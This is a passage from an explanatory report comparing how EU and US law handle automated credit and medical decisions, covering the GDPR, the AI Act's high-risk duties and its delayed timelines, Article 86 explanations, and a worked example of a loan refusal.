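Both judgments apply only to decisions that are automated in the GDPR's sense. Decisions about hospital patients will rarely qualify, because a radiologist who reads the scan and considers the software's output has made the decision. If courts extended the reasoning in SCHUFA to medicine, a hospital that almost always followed a triage score would find it harder to argue that its staff made the decisions. The rules may change. According to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package.

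### The AI Act's duties and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, except for software that detects fraud. A medical device with AI usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, if device law requires an outside body to certify it.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documents, design the system to log its operation, and give users instructions that let them interpret its outputs. Users must keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee the system. A lender must also assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Most of these records would help an auditor, especially the logs, which many hospitals and lenders lack.

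#### The right to an explanation

Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on the output of a high-risk system and had legal or similarly significant adverse effects. The user of the system, such as a lender, has to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The main difference from the GDPR is that this duty applies even if a human made the final choice. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* makes the same point and notes that the developer doesn't have to answer these requests.

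To explain the system's role, a lender needs evidence about the whole decision, including the loan officer's notes, the score threshold, and a record of whether the officer ever decides against the score.

Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, so a patient whose scan went through a certified classifier can't use it to demand an explanation. Emergency triage systems are an exception because Annex III lists them. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone refused credit by a fully automatic process would rely on the GDPR.

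#### When the duties apply

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July, sets the current dates.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, in its extended form | 27 July 2026 |
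| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| High-risk duties for credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change Article 86, so it still applies from its original date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation before then, though an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The lender's reading seems stronger, because it is hard to see why the EU would enforce a right about high-risk systems before the classification took effect, but the text is ambiguous.

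Older models may stay outside the Act for much longer. If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to the companies that supply and use it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this rule also exempts them from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private lender could keep using a 2027 credit model outside the Act indefinitely. If the lender retrains the model, an auditor may have to determine whether its design has changed significantly.

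#### Sensitive data for bias tests

The amendments also add Article 4a, which lets both developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Auditors of US lending often lack such data and have to guess applicants' race. Under Article 4a, developers and users must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

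One condition could be awkward for outside auditors because it bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. A lender could run the auditor's code itself and return only the totals for each group, but the auditor would then depend on the lender to run it honestly. The tests are also optional for most users, because Article 4a permits them but does not require them.

#### Medical devices may leave the main regime

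Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the July amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it. This may change, because by August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that developers can skip the matching duties in the Act.

The European Parliament is considering a larger change. In December 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Device rules would become the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, as reported in RAPS's *EU Parliament’s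 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a final text, and until they do, developers of medical AI are preparing for duties in 2028 that may never apply to them directly.

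### One refusal, two replies

The two-input credit model shows how these laws would apply to the same applicant. The applicant uses most of their available credit and recently missed a payment. The model gives a score of 2.5, and the lender automatically refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The lender | The lender, or a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score |
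| When | Within 30 days of a complete application, though the lender may wait for a request before giving reasons | Usually within a month of a request |
| Core of the reply | Credit use too high; recent missed payment | Which data the lender used and how, perhaps with changes that would have led to approval |
| Main audit finding | Contribution of each group of inputs | Sensitivity of the decision to changes in the data |
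| Choice that can alter the reply | Reference population and grouping | Cut-off and choice of alternatives |

A lender that compares the applicant with people who have neither problem would list credit use first and the missed payment second in the US notice. An auditor would ask for the reference population and the grouping, recompute the contributions and check the reason codes.

For the European reply, the lender could rerun the model with each problem removed in turn. Removing either one brings the score below the cut-off, so the lender can truthfully write that it would have approved the loan if either problem had been absent. With a cut-off of −1, that statement would be false, so an auditor checking the European reply has to know which cut-off applied that day.

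Suppose the lender also has a rule, separate from the model, that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and this applicant has one. The US notice must then list the bankruptcy. The European lender can't promise that lower credit use would have led to approval, although the score alone suggests it, because the bankruptcy rule would still have led to refusal. In either country, an auditor who tested only the model would miss this rule and approve a misleading letter.

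The European reply should also reveal inputs that the US notice leaves out. If the lender used the applicant's address but it had only a small effect, the address would not appear in a list of four principal reasons. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the applicant is entitled to know that the lender used it, and the general right of access lets them check that the address on file is correct. The applicant might then ask whether the address is a proxy for ethnicity. They can't answer that from one letter, but a regulator could investigate.

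If a loan officer reviews the score and makes a genuine decision, the US applicant is still entitled to the reasons, which must now include whatever influenced the officer. The European applicant may lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR, because the decision is no longer solely automated, and may have to wait until December 2027 to use Article 86. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive partly fills this gap. Under national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involved automated processing of personal data, and for a person to review the decision.
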